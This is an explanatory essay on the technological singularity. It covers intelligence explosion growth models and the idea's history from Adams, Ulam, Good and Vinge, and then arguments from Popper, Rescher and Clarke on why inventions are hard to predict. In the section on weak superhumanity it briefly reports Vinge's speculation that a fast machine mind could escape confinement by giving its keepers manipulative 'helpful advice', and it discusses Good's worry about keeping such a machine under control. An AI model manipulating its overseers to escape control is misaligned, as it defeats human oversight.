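# Recursive self-improvement and the technological singularity: could accelerating invention make the future unimaginable?

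## What the singularity argument says

The technological singularity is a proposed point at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that people living before it cannot foresee life after it. The name comes from astrophysics, where a singularity is the centre of a black hole, at which the known laws of physics break down. Around it lies an event horizon, from behind which no light escapes. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, credits the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge with applying the metaphor to human history. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) lists nine meanings the term has since acquired. Most of them draw on one argument about who, or what, does the inventing.

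The argument is easier to judge through a hypothetical person, such as a literate, curious Roman in AD 1 who meets a visitor from the present and hears about vaccines, stock markets and the internet.

### The argument in five steps

1. Invention has made our world strange to people of ancient societies, the Roman among them.
2. The pace of invention depends on who does the inventing.
3. Machines could come to do the inventing, including the invention of better machines, and the pace would then rise.
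4. A gulf as wide as the one since antiquity could therefore open within years.
5. People living before such a gulf could not imagine what lay beyond it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) supports the second with a comparison to evolution. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because possible solutions have to be tried out in the real world. Humans can try them out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speed would bring a similar jump, and Vinge expected developments that people had put "a million years" away to arrive within a century. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued similarly, in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2007), that all technology so far has come out of human brains,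 so a technology that improves on brains changes the source of all other technology.

The comparison shows that a new kind of inventor once changed the pace enormously. But it provides no estimate of the next change, and it leaves out the parts of invention other than thinking. Developing a vaccine, for example, also takes months of waiting to see who falls ill. Slow steps like this are bottlenecks, which limit the whole process however fast the other steps become.

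The third step contains a loop called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are then better at building the next ones. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term broadly. It covers laboratories where people still do almost all the work, laboratories where machines do all of it, and loops whose gains soon fade. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid rise in machine ability driven by this loop; the phrase goes back to the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Yudkowsky compared the difference between a loop that fades and one that explodes to a nuclear chain reaction, which runs away only if each fission sets off, on average, more than one other. An improvement to an AI system would likewise have to lead to more than one further improvement of similar size.

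Such a rise could end in superintelligence, a machine or other mind that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Vinge thought superintelligence might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain.

The fourth step depends on how much faster machines would invent, which the first three steps do not establish. One way to measure the gulf between AD 1 and today is in years of progress at today's rate. The two thousand years since AD 1 contain far fewer than two thousand of these, because invention was much slower for most of that time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they contain two hundred. Machines that invented ten times as fast as people do now would then open a second gulf of that width in twenty years, and machines a hundred times as fast would do so in two. A change this large "within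 years" therefore requires invention to be many times faster than it is today, and much depends on whether it keeps accelerating.

### Two kinds of growth

Let A be the level of technology on any scale, set to 1 today. If technology grows by a constant percentage each year, then dA/dt = gA, where dA/dt is the yearly gain and g is the fixed fraction. This is exponential growth, so A doubles at regular intervals. With g = 0.02 a year, A doubles about every 35 years and takes almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion, uses the 350-year figure in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) to show that even exponential growth can be too slow to produce one.

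If inventors improve along with their inventions, doubling the technology doubles both what they have to build on and their productivity, so the yearly gain quadruples. The formula becomes dA/dt = gA^2. For the same starting value and g, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.02t), where t is in years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. Each takes half as long as the last, so any number of doublings fits into 50 years, and the curve reaches infinity at year 50. In this pattern, called hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with A, from 2% a year at the start to 4% when A is 2 and 16% when A is 8.

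| Year | A under exponential growth | A under hyperbolic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 37.5 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 43.75 | 2.4 | 8 |
| 49.95 | 2.7 | 1,000 |

Year 50 is the finite-time singularity of this curve. When A reaches 1,000, about eighteen days remain, and the next doubling must take nine of them. When A reaches a million, the next doubling must take thirteen minutes. Nobody can build a chip factory or finish a drug trial in that time. Some limit that the formula leaves out, too small to notice at the start, must therefore slow growth before year 50, so the date is only an upper bound on how long the formula can hold. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to go to infinity. He recommends reading a singularity in a model as physicists do, as a sign that something unmodelled takes over earlier. Thorstad recalls one such model, a famous 1960 formula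 that projected an infinite human population in 2026. The actual population that year was a little over eight billion.

The curve could still be dangerous. Ord observes that a hyperbola may fit only a short stretch of time and still describe an enormous rise in ability, if the limit lies many orders of magnitude above the starting level. Rapid change also doesn't require a hyperbola. If AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

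### Three claims under one name

The word "singularity" commonly covers three claims: that change will become very fast, that minds far more intelligent than ours will appear, and that the future cannot be known. Sandberg listed nine meanings of the word and found that they mainly fall into groups matching these claims, a grouping he traced to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 1998. Any one of the claims could be true while the other two were false.

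If machines matched a competent human researcher but never surpassed one, millions of copies working day and night might make research run ten times as fast. Forecasters could still see much of what was coming, since a good part of it would be today's research agenda finished early. Vinge would not have called this a singularity, because he considered superhuman minds essential to one. Without them, he expected only "a glut of technical riches" that society never properly absorbed. He also doubted that faster thinking alone would achieve much, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

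Superintelligence could also come without any acceleration. Sandberg describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises at a steady rate from far below, through the narrow human range and beyond. Onlookers might still be astonished, because they had paid little attention to the earlier progress. If the machine had to wait years for the result of every experiment, the world might change no faster than it does now. And if its makers used it only to prove theorems that mathematicians had already stated, people could forecast most of ordinary life about as well as before.

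An ancient Roman also faced an unknowable future. He could not have foreseen the world of 2026, even though change was slow for most of the time in between and no superhuman mind contributed to it.

Treating the claims as one makes evidence for any of them seem to support the others. A chart of ever faster computer chips is evidence about speed, but not about whether people could understand what came afterwards. Similarly, an objection to one claim may not apply to the others. Thorstad argues against the view that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a sharp break in human history, and his objections are to the growth. Even if he is right about that, the future could still be unknowable.

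The claims even conflict in their strongest forms, as Yudkowsky argued in the MIRI post. Someone who extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines and on to 2099 has to deny that such machines would make the future unpredictable or speed anything up. Vinge, however, believed that two of the claims are linked as cause and effect. In a 2008 interview with David Orban, *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said that if superhuman minds do not appear, progress too fast for people to understand probably will not happen either. That is a substantive prediction, though, and someone could accept one claim and reject the other.

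### What "unimaginable" can mean

The fifth step is also ambiguous. A development may be unpredicted, meaning nobody foresaw it; unpredictable, meaning nobody could have foreseen it with what people knew at the time; or unintelligible, meaning nobody could understand it even if told about it.

Vaccines were arguably unpredicted rather than unimaginable. An educated Roman could have read in Thucydides that survivors of the plague at Athens did not die of it if they caught it again. He could also have read in Varro, who wrote a few decades before AD 1, that marshes breed creatures too small to see, which enter the body through the mouth and nose and cause disease. Giving people a mild case of a disease on purpose is not a very distant idea from these, though as far as anyone knows, no Roman thought of it.

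A Roman could not have predicted the internet, because nothing he could observe pointed to electrons or semiconductors, and he had no reason to look for them. But he would have been right to predict that people two thousand years later would still marry, borrow money and bury their dead. A prediction horizon, the time beyond which forecasts are no better than guesses, therefore depends on the kind of forecast.

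Stock markets fall somewhere between the two. The Roman partnerships that collected taxes for the state had shares, though historians dispute how freely these were traded, and a bold Roman might have predicted a permanent market in them. But he would hardly have foreseen how such a market would affect people's lives, for example that a retired schoolteacher's income could depend on it.

The Roman could understand all three. He would grasp the idea of a vaccine in minutes and a stock market in an afternoon. The internet would take longer, but he would understand most of it if it were described as letters that arrive at once and a library anyone can use from anywhere. Like most of its users, he would have to take its workings on trust.

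This weakens the fifth step. The difference between Rome and the present is good evidence that people can't predict a very different future, but not that they couldn't understand it. If anything, it suggests that they could. Vinge, however, meant that the future would be impossible to understand. He told another interviewer, Jayme Lynn Blaschke, that the world afterwards is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". He accordingly used an animal as his comparison when he spoke to Orban, saying that a goldfish could not understand what the two of them were doing that afternoon.

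A goldfish can't understand the interview because it has a different kind of mind, and fast change alone doesn't produce that difference. So if the fifth step means "unintelligible", it depends entirely on superintelligence, and the example of the Roman doesn't support it. It is also unclear whether a superintelligence would be as far beyond people's understanding as people are beyond a goldfish's, since people have language and can have strange things explained to them piece by piece.

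The main objection to the argument is that what people imagine, including superintelligent machines, is a poor guide to the future, because inventions that nobody imagined do most to shape it.

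## 1904 to 1993: from a law of acceleration to Vinge's singularity

The steps of the singularity argument came together over almost ninety years, and the earliest version had no thinking machines in it.

### Henry Adams's law of acceleration

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography *The Education of Henry Adams*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) used coal to measure how fast society was speeding up. The power that the world got from coal had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a factor of about 64 over the sixty years. Part of the gain came from better engines. Adams reckoned that the engines of 1900 drew three or four times as much power from each ton as those of 1840, so the tonnage had to grow only sixteen to twenty-one times.

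Adams checked his estimate that power doubled every ten years against ocean steamers. In 1905 anyone could cross the ocean on a ship of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gives 234 horsepower for 1835, which he found accurate enough. He had no comparable figures for heat, electricity or the newly discovered radiation, and guessed that the ten-year ratio was, if anything, too low for them. He had no statistics for the years before 1820, so he supposed that power had doubled every twenty-five or fifty years in the eighteenth century, applied the same rate back to 1400, and left it to statisticians to correct him.

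Growth in Adams's law is faster than exponential because the doubling time itself shortens, from twenty-five years or more to ten. Adams assumed this shortening rather than measuring it. A constant doubling time of ten years would give only exponential growth.

Adams then extended the law to the year 2000. He predicted that an American living then would control unlimited power, think in "complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind", and find the nineteenth century as childlike as the fourth. The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill had expected growth to level off, but Adams answered that a law of acceleration would not relax for human convenience. He took the discovery of radium as proof that energy was inexhaustible. But world energy use grew only about tenfold in the twentieth century, whereas doubling every ten years would have made it a thousand times larger. A visitor from 1904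 would still have found the year 2000 very strange, so that strangeness did not require energy use to double every decade.

In 1909 Adams tried to work out dates. His essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, borrows from the physical chemistry of Willard Gibbs. Water turns to steam at a critical point that depends on temperature and pressure, and Adams supposed that human thought passes from one phase to the next similarly. A religious phase lasted until about 1600, when Galileo and his contemporaries began a mechanical one. An electric phase would follow, and then an "ethereal" phase of pure mathematics. He assumed that the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before it.

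| Phase | If the mechanical phase ended in 1900 | If it ended in 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 300 years, to 1900 | 400 years, to 2000 |
| Electric | 17.5 years, to 1917 | 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | 4 years, to 1921 | 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

Thought would reach the limit of its possibilities at the end of the last phase. Adams gave only the final date for the case in the right-hand column, and the other figures follow from his rule. Applied backwards, the rule gives the religious phase 90,000 years, close to the 100,000 years that anthropologists of his time wanted as a minimum for the age of human thought.

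Adams's dates depend on his arbitrary choice to count in years. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months would end the electric phase in 1905. Counting in decades would end it around 1955. The formula also gives no final date. Repeated square roots shrink towards one year, so new phases would keep arriving about once a year for ever. Adams put the end of thought in 1921 only because he could conceive of no phase after pure mathematics.

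Adams said that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing". He thought that what followed might be a long stationary period of the kind Mill foresaw, or a change as great as that from water to vapour. He had used physics to argue that history was accelerating, and a year later he used the second law of thermodynamics to argue that civilisation was running down (Burich, 1987, *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History*).

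In his 1909 essay, Adams also noted that the average man of 1850 could understand Darwin but not the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. He took this as a sign that thought had moved beyond ordinary minds. But physics undergraduates now routinely learn Maxwell's equations, so Adams was seeing a subject that nobody had yet learned to teach.

He also imagined an ape of a hundred thousand years ago wondering what his kind might become. The ape would have wanted to swim like a fish and soar like a bird, but he would have felt no need of a mind and no wish to become a mathematician. The ape considered only abilities he already admired, so he missed the one that mattered. Because his mistake has nothing to do with speed, the example is closer to the objection that unimagined inventions decide the future than to any law of acceleration.

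### Ulam's report of a conversation

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of the mathematician and computer pioneer, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress, he wrote, seemed to lead towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which people could not go on living as they had.

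In his one sentence on the subject, Ulam wrote only that change is accelerating and seems to be heading for a break. He didn't mention thinking machines, give a date or a cause, or claim that nobody could understand what came afterwards. A nuclear war would also end human affairs as we know them, and people in 1958 understood that prospect quite well.

The wording may not be von Neumann's. Ulam did not put this sentence in quotation marks, though he did quote the one before it, in which von Neumann worried that humanity might lose interest in science altogether. Ulam (1957) also admitted in a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that he had written the first draft in a hurry to meet a deadline.

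In mathematics, an "essential singularity" is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, rather than settling down or simply growing towards infinity. The memoir doesn't make clear whether the two men meant the term technically. If they did, they were thinking of a point that nobody could reach by extending the past, rather than a curve that shoots upwards.

Von Neumann's own writing suggests a more practical worry, that ever more powerful technology was dangerous on a planet of fixed size. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he argued that the industrial revolution had been safe as long as it had new territory to spread into, and that it ran out of room in the first half of the twentieth century. Ulam recalled that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War had been amazingly correct, though he had wrongly thought another calamity extremely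 likely almost as soon as it ended.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea that machines might take over inventing came from people who worked with early computers. In 1951 Alan Turing thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) includes the passage in a timeline of early arguments. I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, added in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could be put to work designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur.

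Six years later, Good gave the argument its best-known form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Most of the paper's nearly sixty pages are about the human brain and how it handles meaning. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up one paragraph near the beginning, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. A machine that outdid every mathematician but wrote poor novels would not qualify. He pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.

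The inference is sound for one step. People built the first such machine, and it surpasses people at building machines, so it should be able to improve on their work, which includes itself. But Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which takes many steps in quick succession. That conclusion depends on a premise he didn't state, that improvements don't get harder to find faster than the designer gets better at finding them.

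Suppose that each machine is 10% better at design than the one before, and that the first redesign takes a year. If each improvement takes 5% more work than the last, each redesign takes slightly less time than the one before, and any number of them fits into 22 years. If each improvement takes 20% more work, each redesign takes about 9% longer, and the tenth takes more than two years. The machines keep improving in the second case too, but there is no intelligence explosion. Good's definition is compatible with both cases, and serious attempts to determine which one AI research resembles began only decades later.

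Good (1962) expected work on artificial intelligence to expand exponentially for about eight years, and found it "not easy to see where the saturation point will be" for its applications. He was admitting that he did not know where growth would stop, which is hard to reconcile with his use of "unquestionably".

Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often repeat the sentence without the condition, and organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good ends the sentence before it. The condition makes Good's promise of a life of ease depend on a problem he hadn't solved. The solution he hints at is circular, because people could trust such advice only from a machine that was already under control. In 1959 he had written that the outcome might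 be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. He nevertheless opened the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Forecasts made with that level of confidence can be wrong almost half the time, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement. His guess about the method has held up better than his date. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks, though none of them meets his definition. He did not presume to guess the principles behind later machines, because ultraintelligent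 machines would design them.

### Vinge's wall across the future

Good found it curious that hardly anyone outside science fiction made his point. Vinge, a science-fiction writer, came to it partly because he had difficulty with plots. By his own account, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He put the idea into print in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, he wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will have reached a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He added that the prospect already troubled some writers, since a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

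In the novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge found another way to write about a singularity without showing it. His characters emerge from millions of years in stasis to find that the rest of humanity vanished in the twenty-third century. Those who entered stasis latest own the most advanced machines, but all of them entered before the disappearance, and they disagree about whether humanity died out or turned into something else. Vinge admitted in *Technological Singularity*, a later revision of his 1993 essay, that science-fiction writers keep a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or holding them at a safe distance from the plot.

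Vinge set out the whole argument in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He said that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully from known science, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable millions of years away, but now even an empire within the solar system seemed to belong to a time when humans would no longer be in charge.

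These writers had thought harder than most people about the future, so the wall they hit is some evidence that the future is hard to predict. But a novelist needs characters whom readers can follow from one scene to the next. A world run by superhuman minds could be nearly impossible to write a novel about and still be predictable in the broad terms an insurer or an engineer would want.

### Four routes and the argument from speed

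Vinge's four routes to superhuman minds were AI, computer networks that might "wake up" together with their users, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He was more confident because there were several routes. That reason is weaker if the routes can fail together, and Vinge also said that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. Disappointing hardware progress could therefore block all three.

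Vinge thought that improving people with machines, which he called intelligence amplification, was probably a much easier route to superhuman ability than AI alone, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. He proposed chess tournaments for mixed teams of people and computers, and interfaces that would free users from sitting at a desk. The internet was advancing fastest, and he thought it might bring on the singularity before anything else. Chess players did hold such tournaments, and most people now carry such an interface in a pocket, but by 2026 AI had gone much further towards superhuman ability than any other route.

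The step from human thought to faster machines is unlike the step from natural selection to human thought, though Vinge treats one as a repeat of the other in his argument from speed. Human thought made trials much faster because people could run them in a mental model of the world instead of in the world itself. A machine that ran the same kind of model at higher speed would not make a comparable change, because its trials would still take place in a model.

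Vinge saw part of this difficulty. He called a mind of human quality running fast "weak superhumanity". At a million times human speed, it would experience about 19,000 years in one calendar week. He thought this would give it ample time to escape confinement by giving its slower keepers "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free, though he also expected it to burn out within a few weeks. "Strong superhumanity" would be a mind of higher quality, though he admitted it was hard to say precisely what that would be like. His claims about an unknowable future depend on strong superhumanity, which faster hardware alone does not produce.

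### From "smarter than us" to "unknowable to us"

Vinge had "only analogies" for what would happen in the months after the event, and he chose the rise of humans among the animals. He used it to show how large the change would be. He also used it against Good's hope of a docile machine, arguing that the machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. He concluded from it that people could not know what lay ahead. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of early predictions, he moved within a few sentences from machines smarter than any human to a future that is "completely unknowable beyond that point".

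Vinge told the magazine *Locus* in 2001 that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from people (the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reprints the remarks). He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's. Both expected progress to carry the world beyond what people could know, but Vinge thought the fundamental cause would be technology creating something smarter than a human being.

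This step rests on three assumptions. The first is that the gap between people and the new minds would resemble the one between rabbits and people, where explanation fails completely, rather than the one between passengers and aeroplane engineers. The second is that the new minds would remake nearly everything people care to predict, rather than leave large parts of ordinary life alone. The third is that what people already know about such minds, for example that they too must obey the laws of physics, would help little in forecasting. Vinge argued for none of these assumptions at any length, and later writers have disputed all three.

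Vinge still made several predictions about the future, and he believed that the best guesses would come from thinking about strong superhumanity. Superhuman minds would exchange information far faster than speech allows. They would copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a self could grow or shrink to fit the problem. Machines of human-level intelligence would still do the lowlier work. Ideas of good and evil that rest on separate, unchanging selves would no longer fit, though he thought that some notions of ethics would survive. A reader can follow these forecasts. Vinge seems to have thought that we could not know how such a life would feel from the inside, which is a much narrower claim than "completely unknowable".

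Vinge doubted that improving a person's mind until it could understand the new world would help the person who wanted to know. He told the interviewer Kevin Kelly, in Wired's *Singular Visionary*, that a creature a million times larger than Kelly in intellect and feeling would resemble him about as much as he resembled the zygote he grew from. It would be "the end of Kevin Kelly", even though the creature might understand everything.

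### How Vinge's dates have fared

Vinge made two forecasts in 1993 that people often treat as one. In the abstract of his essay, he wrote that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. In the text, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave these dates because an acquaintance, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, and Vinge wanted to avoid a date that kept receding.

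Both forecasts rest mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants agreed that machines would match the computing power of a human brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's range. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed. If so, the computers of the time were as much as ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, and thought that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain.

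He also described how the world would look if no singularity was coming. Hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate its increasingly complex design. People would have very powerful machines, and perhaps a golden age, but progress would end. He took this possibility seriously enough to give a talk in 2007 titled *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* Hardware did not level off. The clock speeds of single processors stalled in the mid-2000s, mostly because of heat, but total computing power kept rising as manufacturers used many processors in parallel.

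The thirty years in Vinge's forecast ended in March 2023. In late 2026, AI systems surpass specialists at some kinds of intellectual work and help to build their successors, but no known machine far exceeds the best people at nearly all of it, and the human era has not ended. Nobody has shown that the means to build such a machine existed in 2023 and went unused, so the forecast in the abstract has failed, at least on its most natural reading. The wider range still has about four years left.

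## 1957 to 1992: the argument that inventions cannot be foreseen

Vinge thought that the future becomes unknowable once minds greater than ours appear. The philosopher Karl Popper had already argued that the course of history is unpredictable even without such minds, because people cannot know in advance what they will discover.

### Popper's argument against historical prophecy

Popper was attacking historicism, his name for theories that claim to find laws of historical development and predict the next stage from them. His best-known example was Marx's claim that capitalism must give way to socialism. Henry Adams's law of acceleration would also qualify. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper reduced his case to five steps, which McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, examines in turn:

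1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. A theoretical history, comparable to theoretical physics, is therefore impossible.
5. Historicism needs such a theory, so it collapses.

Popper found the second step convincing in itself. If knowledge grows at all, people will know things tomorrow that they do not know today. *Can we predict the future course of history?*, on the blog naimisha_forest, illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of what the internet was and how it would work, it would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery.

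Popper admitted that this was not a proof, but said he had one. It shows that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Suppose a machine tries on Monday to work out the result it will reach on Friday. If it succeeds, it already has the result on Monday, and if the calculation takes until Friday, the answer comes too late to be a prediction. Popper applied the same reasoning to a society of predictors working together.

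The proof covers only a predictor's own results. An outsider who knows more can predict what others will discover, like the visitor who tells a Roman about vaccines. A superintelligence might likewise foresee what human scientists were about to find, but not its own discoveries.

The third step doesn't quite follow from the first two. Weather strongly influences harvests, and nobody can forecast next summer's weather, but farmers still know roughly when they will harvest. Popper allowed for this by limiting his conclusion to historical developments that the growth of knowledge may influence. He also accepted conditional forecasts, such as an economist's prediction of what will follow a tax cut. His argument therefore doesn't rule out the Roman's prediction that people will still marry and bury their dead.

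McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, whose prediction of mass starvation failed because he could not know what people would later learn about farming and population control. But Malthus did allow for better farming. In 1798 he supposed that food output might rise every 25 years by an amount equal to current output, which would make it ten times as large after 225 years, and he thought this generous. The world now has about eight times as many people as in 1798, and more food for each of them, so his figure was roughly right or somewhat low. He was more wrong about population, because families in richer countries chose to have fewer children. He may have been lucky with the food figure, but it shows that someone can estimate the amount of progress without foreseeing any of the inventions behind it.

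### MacIntyre's wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated Popper's second step with a story in *After Virtue* (1981). In the Stone Age, one person predicts to another that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The first describes a rim, spokes and a hub, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel, because he just has. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict the invention of a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to include the concept.

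In 1945 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke described satellites that would relay radio signals around the world. In the 1999 edition of *Profiles of the Future*, quoted at length in Arsov (2025), *Quotes*, he explained why he hadn't tried to patent them. He said he couldn't have done so anyway, but would have tried had he dreamed that the first ones would be working while he was in his forties. His forecast was close enough to an invention for him to think about a patent.

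Building a machine is sometimes more work than describing it, though. The mathematician Charles Babbage worked out the principles of a general-purpose computer by the 1830s. In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke (1962) says Babbage failed to finish it because engineers of the time could not make cogs and gears precisely enough. Engineers built electronic computers on similar principles in the 1940s, so a reader of Babbage could have predicted them a century ahead. MacIntyre's argument applies only where the missing part is the idea, and even his Stone Age prophet would probably also have lacked the tools to make a wheel that turned smoothly on an axle.

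### What the argument leaves open

Popper and MacIntyre argue that no one can state the content of a new discovery in advance. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2012), in *The problem of future knowledge*, agrees but sees no difficulty in predicting that some discovery will come. He compares forecasting to guessing the height of a tree. Someone who guesses 25 feet may well be wrong, but can be certain that it is between an inch and a hundred yards. Forecasts of science also become safer as they become vaguer. The forecast that medicine will be better in fifty years is very safe, but so vague that it would be almost useless to a drug company.

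Some safe forecasts are much more informative than that. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used a gap in his periodic table to predict an unknown element with an atomic weight of about 68 and a density of about 5.9 grams per cubic centimetre. Four years later a French chemist found gallium, whose atomic weight is about 70 and whose density is 5.9. Mendeleev was drawing a consequence from knowledge he already had, as Popper could answer, but much research consists of drawing such consequences and checking them.

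People can also know limits that future inventions must obey. Sadi Carnot showed in 1824 that the temperatures between which a heat engine works limit its efficiency. In modern terms, the limit is 1 − C/H, where the engine takes in heat at temperature H and gives it off at temperature C, both measured from absolute zero. An engine working between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most half the heat it takes in into work. The same limit applies to engines Carnot never saw, such as car engines and gas turbines.

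Finally, people can know what need an invention will meet. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a method of finding longitude at sea, without knowing what the method would be, and the clockmaker John Harrison eventually met the need with a very accurate clock. But a need doesn't guarantee an invention, since people have wanted immortality for thousands of years. Nor does knowing the need reveal how it will be met. People had long wanted protection from disease, and Rescher describes how Louis Pasteur found one way to provide it by accident. While studying chicken cholera, Pasteur mistakenly gave some chickens a weakened culture. They fell ill and recovered, and they stayed healthy when he later gave them a culture strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken.

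Rescher goes further and says that the more important an innovation is, the less predictable it is. But he counts unpredictability as part of importance, so his claim is partly true by definition. If importance means effect on people's lives, the claim needs evidence, and the aeroplane counts against it. It is harder to answer his point that geologists can estimate how much gold remains undiscovered because they know the size of the Earth, but nobody knows how much knowledge there is to find. So nobody can say whether machines that invented much faster than people would soon run short of important discoveries or barely make a start on them.

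### Clarke's two kinds of failure

In *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke divided failed forecasts into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the forecaster has all the relevant facts but refuses to accept what they imply. In a failure of imagination, the forecaster reasons correctly from the known facts but does not allow for a vital fact that is still undiscovered.

Clarke's examples of failures of nerve come mostly from flight. The astronomer Simon Newcomb declared a practical flying machine impossible at about the time the Wright brothers were building one, though the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print. In 1926 a professor named Bickerton calculated that each gram of a projectile needs 15,180 calories to escape the Earth, while a gram of nitroglycerine supplies fewer than 1,500. He concluded that shooting a projectile at the Moon was "basically impossible". Clarke pointed out that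 the fuel doesn't need to escape, since it can burn near the ground as long as it gives its energy to the payload.

Clarke's main example of a failure of imagination is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Astronomers later learned it from starlight with the spectroscope, which Clarke thought no one could have imagined. But Joseph von Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight in 1814, and had seen different lines in the light of some stars. Comte lacked the explanation, which came around 1860, that each chemical element produces its own lines.

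Clarke also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who ridiculed the idea of atomic power because he didn't allow for a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. In 1933, however, a newspaper report of Rutherford's views provoked another physicist, Leo Szilard, to think of a nuclear chain reaction, five years before anyone discovered uranium fission. So often we can tell only afterwards whether a forecaster lacked a fact or failed to see what a known fact meant.

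### The expected and the unexpected

Clarke then drew up two lists of sixteen entries each. The unexpected ones were all real discoveries or inventions that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had foreseen very much in advance. The expected ones were ideas that had been around for hundreds or thousands of years, whether or not anyone had achieved them. These are some of the entries, in no particular pairing:

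| Unexpected | Expected |
|---|---|
| X-rays | Automobiles |
| Nuclear energy | Flying machines |
| Photography | Submarines |
| Sound recording | Telephones |
| Transistors | Immortality |
| Relativity | Invisibility |
| Atomic clocks | Telepathy |

In The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, Kevin Kelly says he knows of no data behind the lists. Several of the unexpected entries also don't meet Clarke's own criterion. Cyrano de Bergerac described books that speak aloud in a story of a voyage to the Moon, published in 1657. *Giphantie*, a French novel of 1760, describes pictures that light leaves on a coated canvas. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into *The World Set Free* in 1914, thirty-one years before the first real one.

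Clarke could reply that none of these writers knew how such a thing would work, but neither did the people who dreamed of flying. His expected entries are mostly abilities that people have always wanted, including swimming and flying, the two that Adams's ape wanted, while his unexpected entries are mostly physical effects and the devices that use them. People seem to be fairly good at naming abilities they want and bad at guessing which undiscovered physical effects will provide them.

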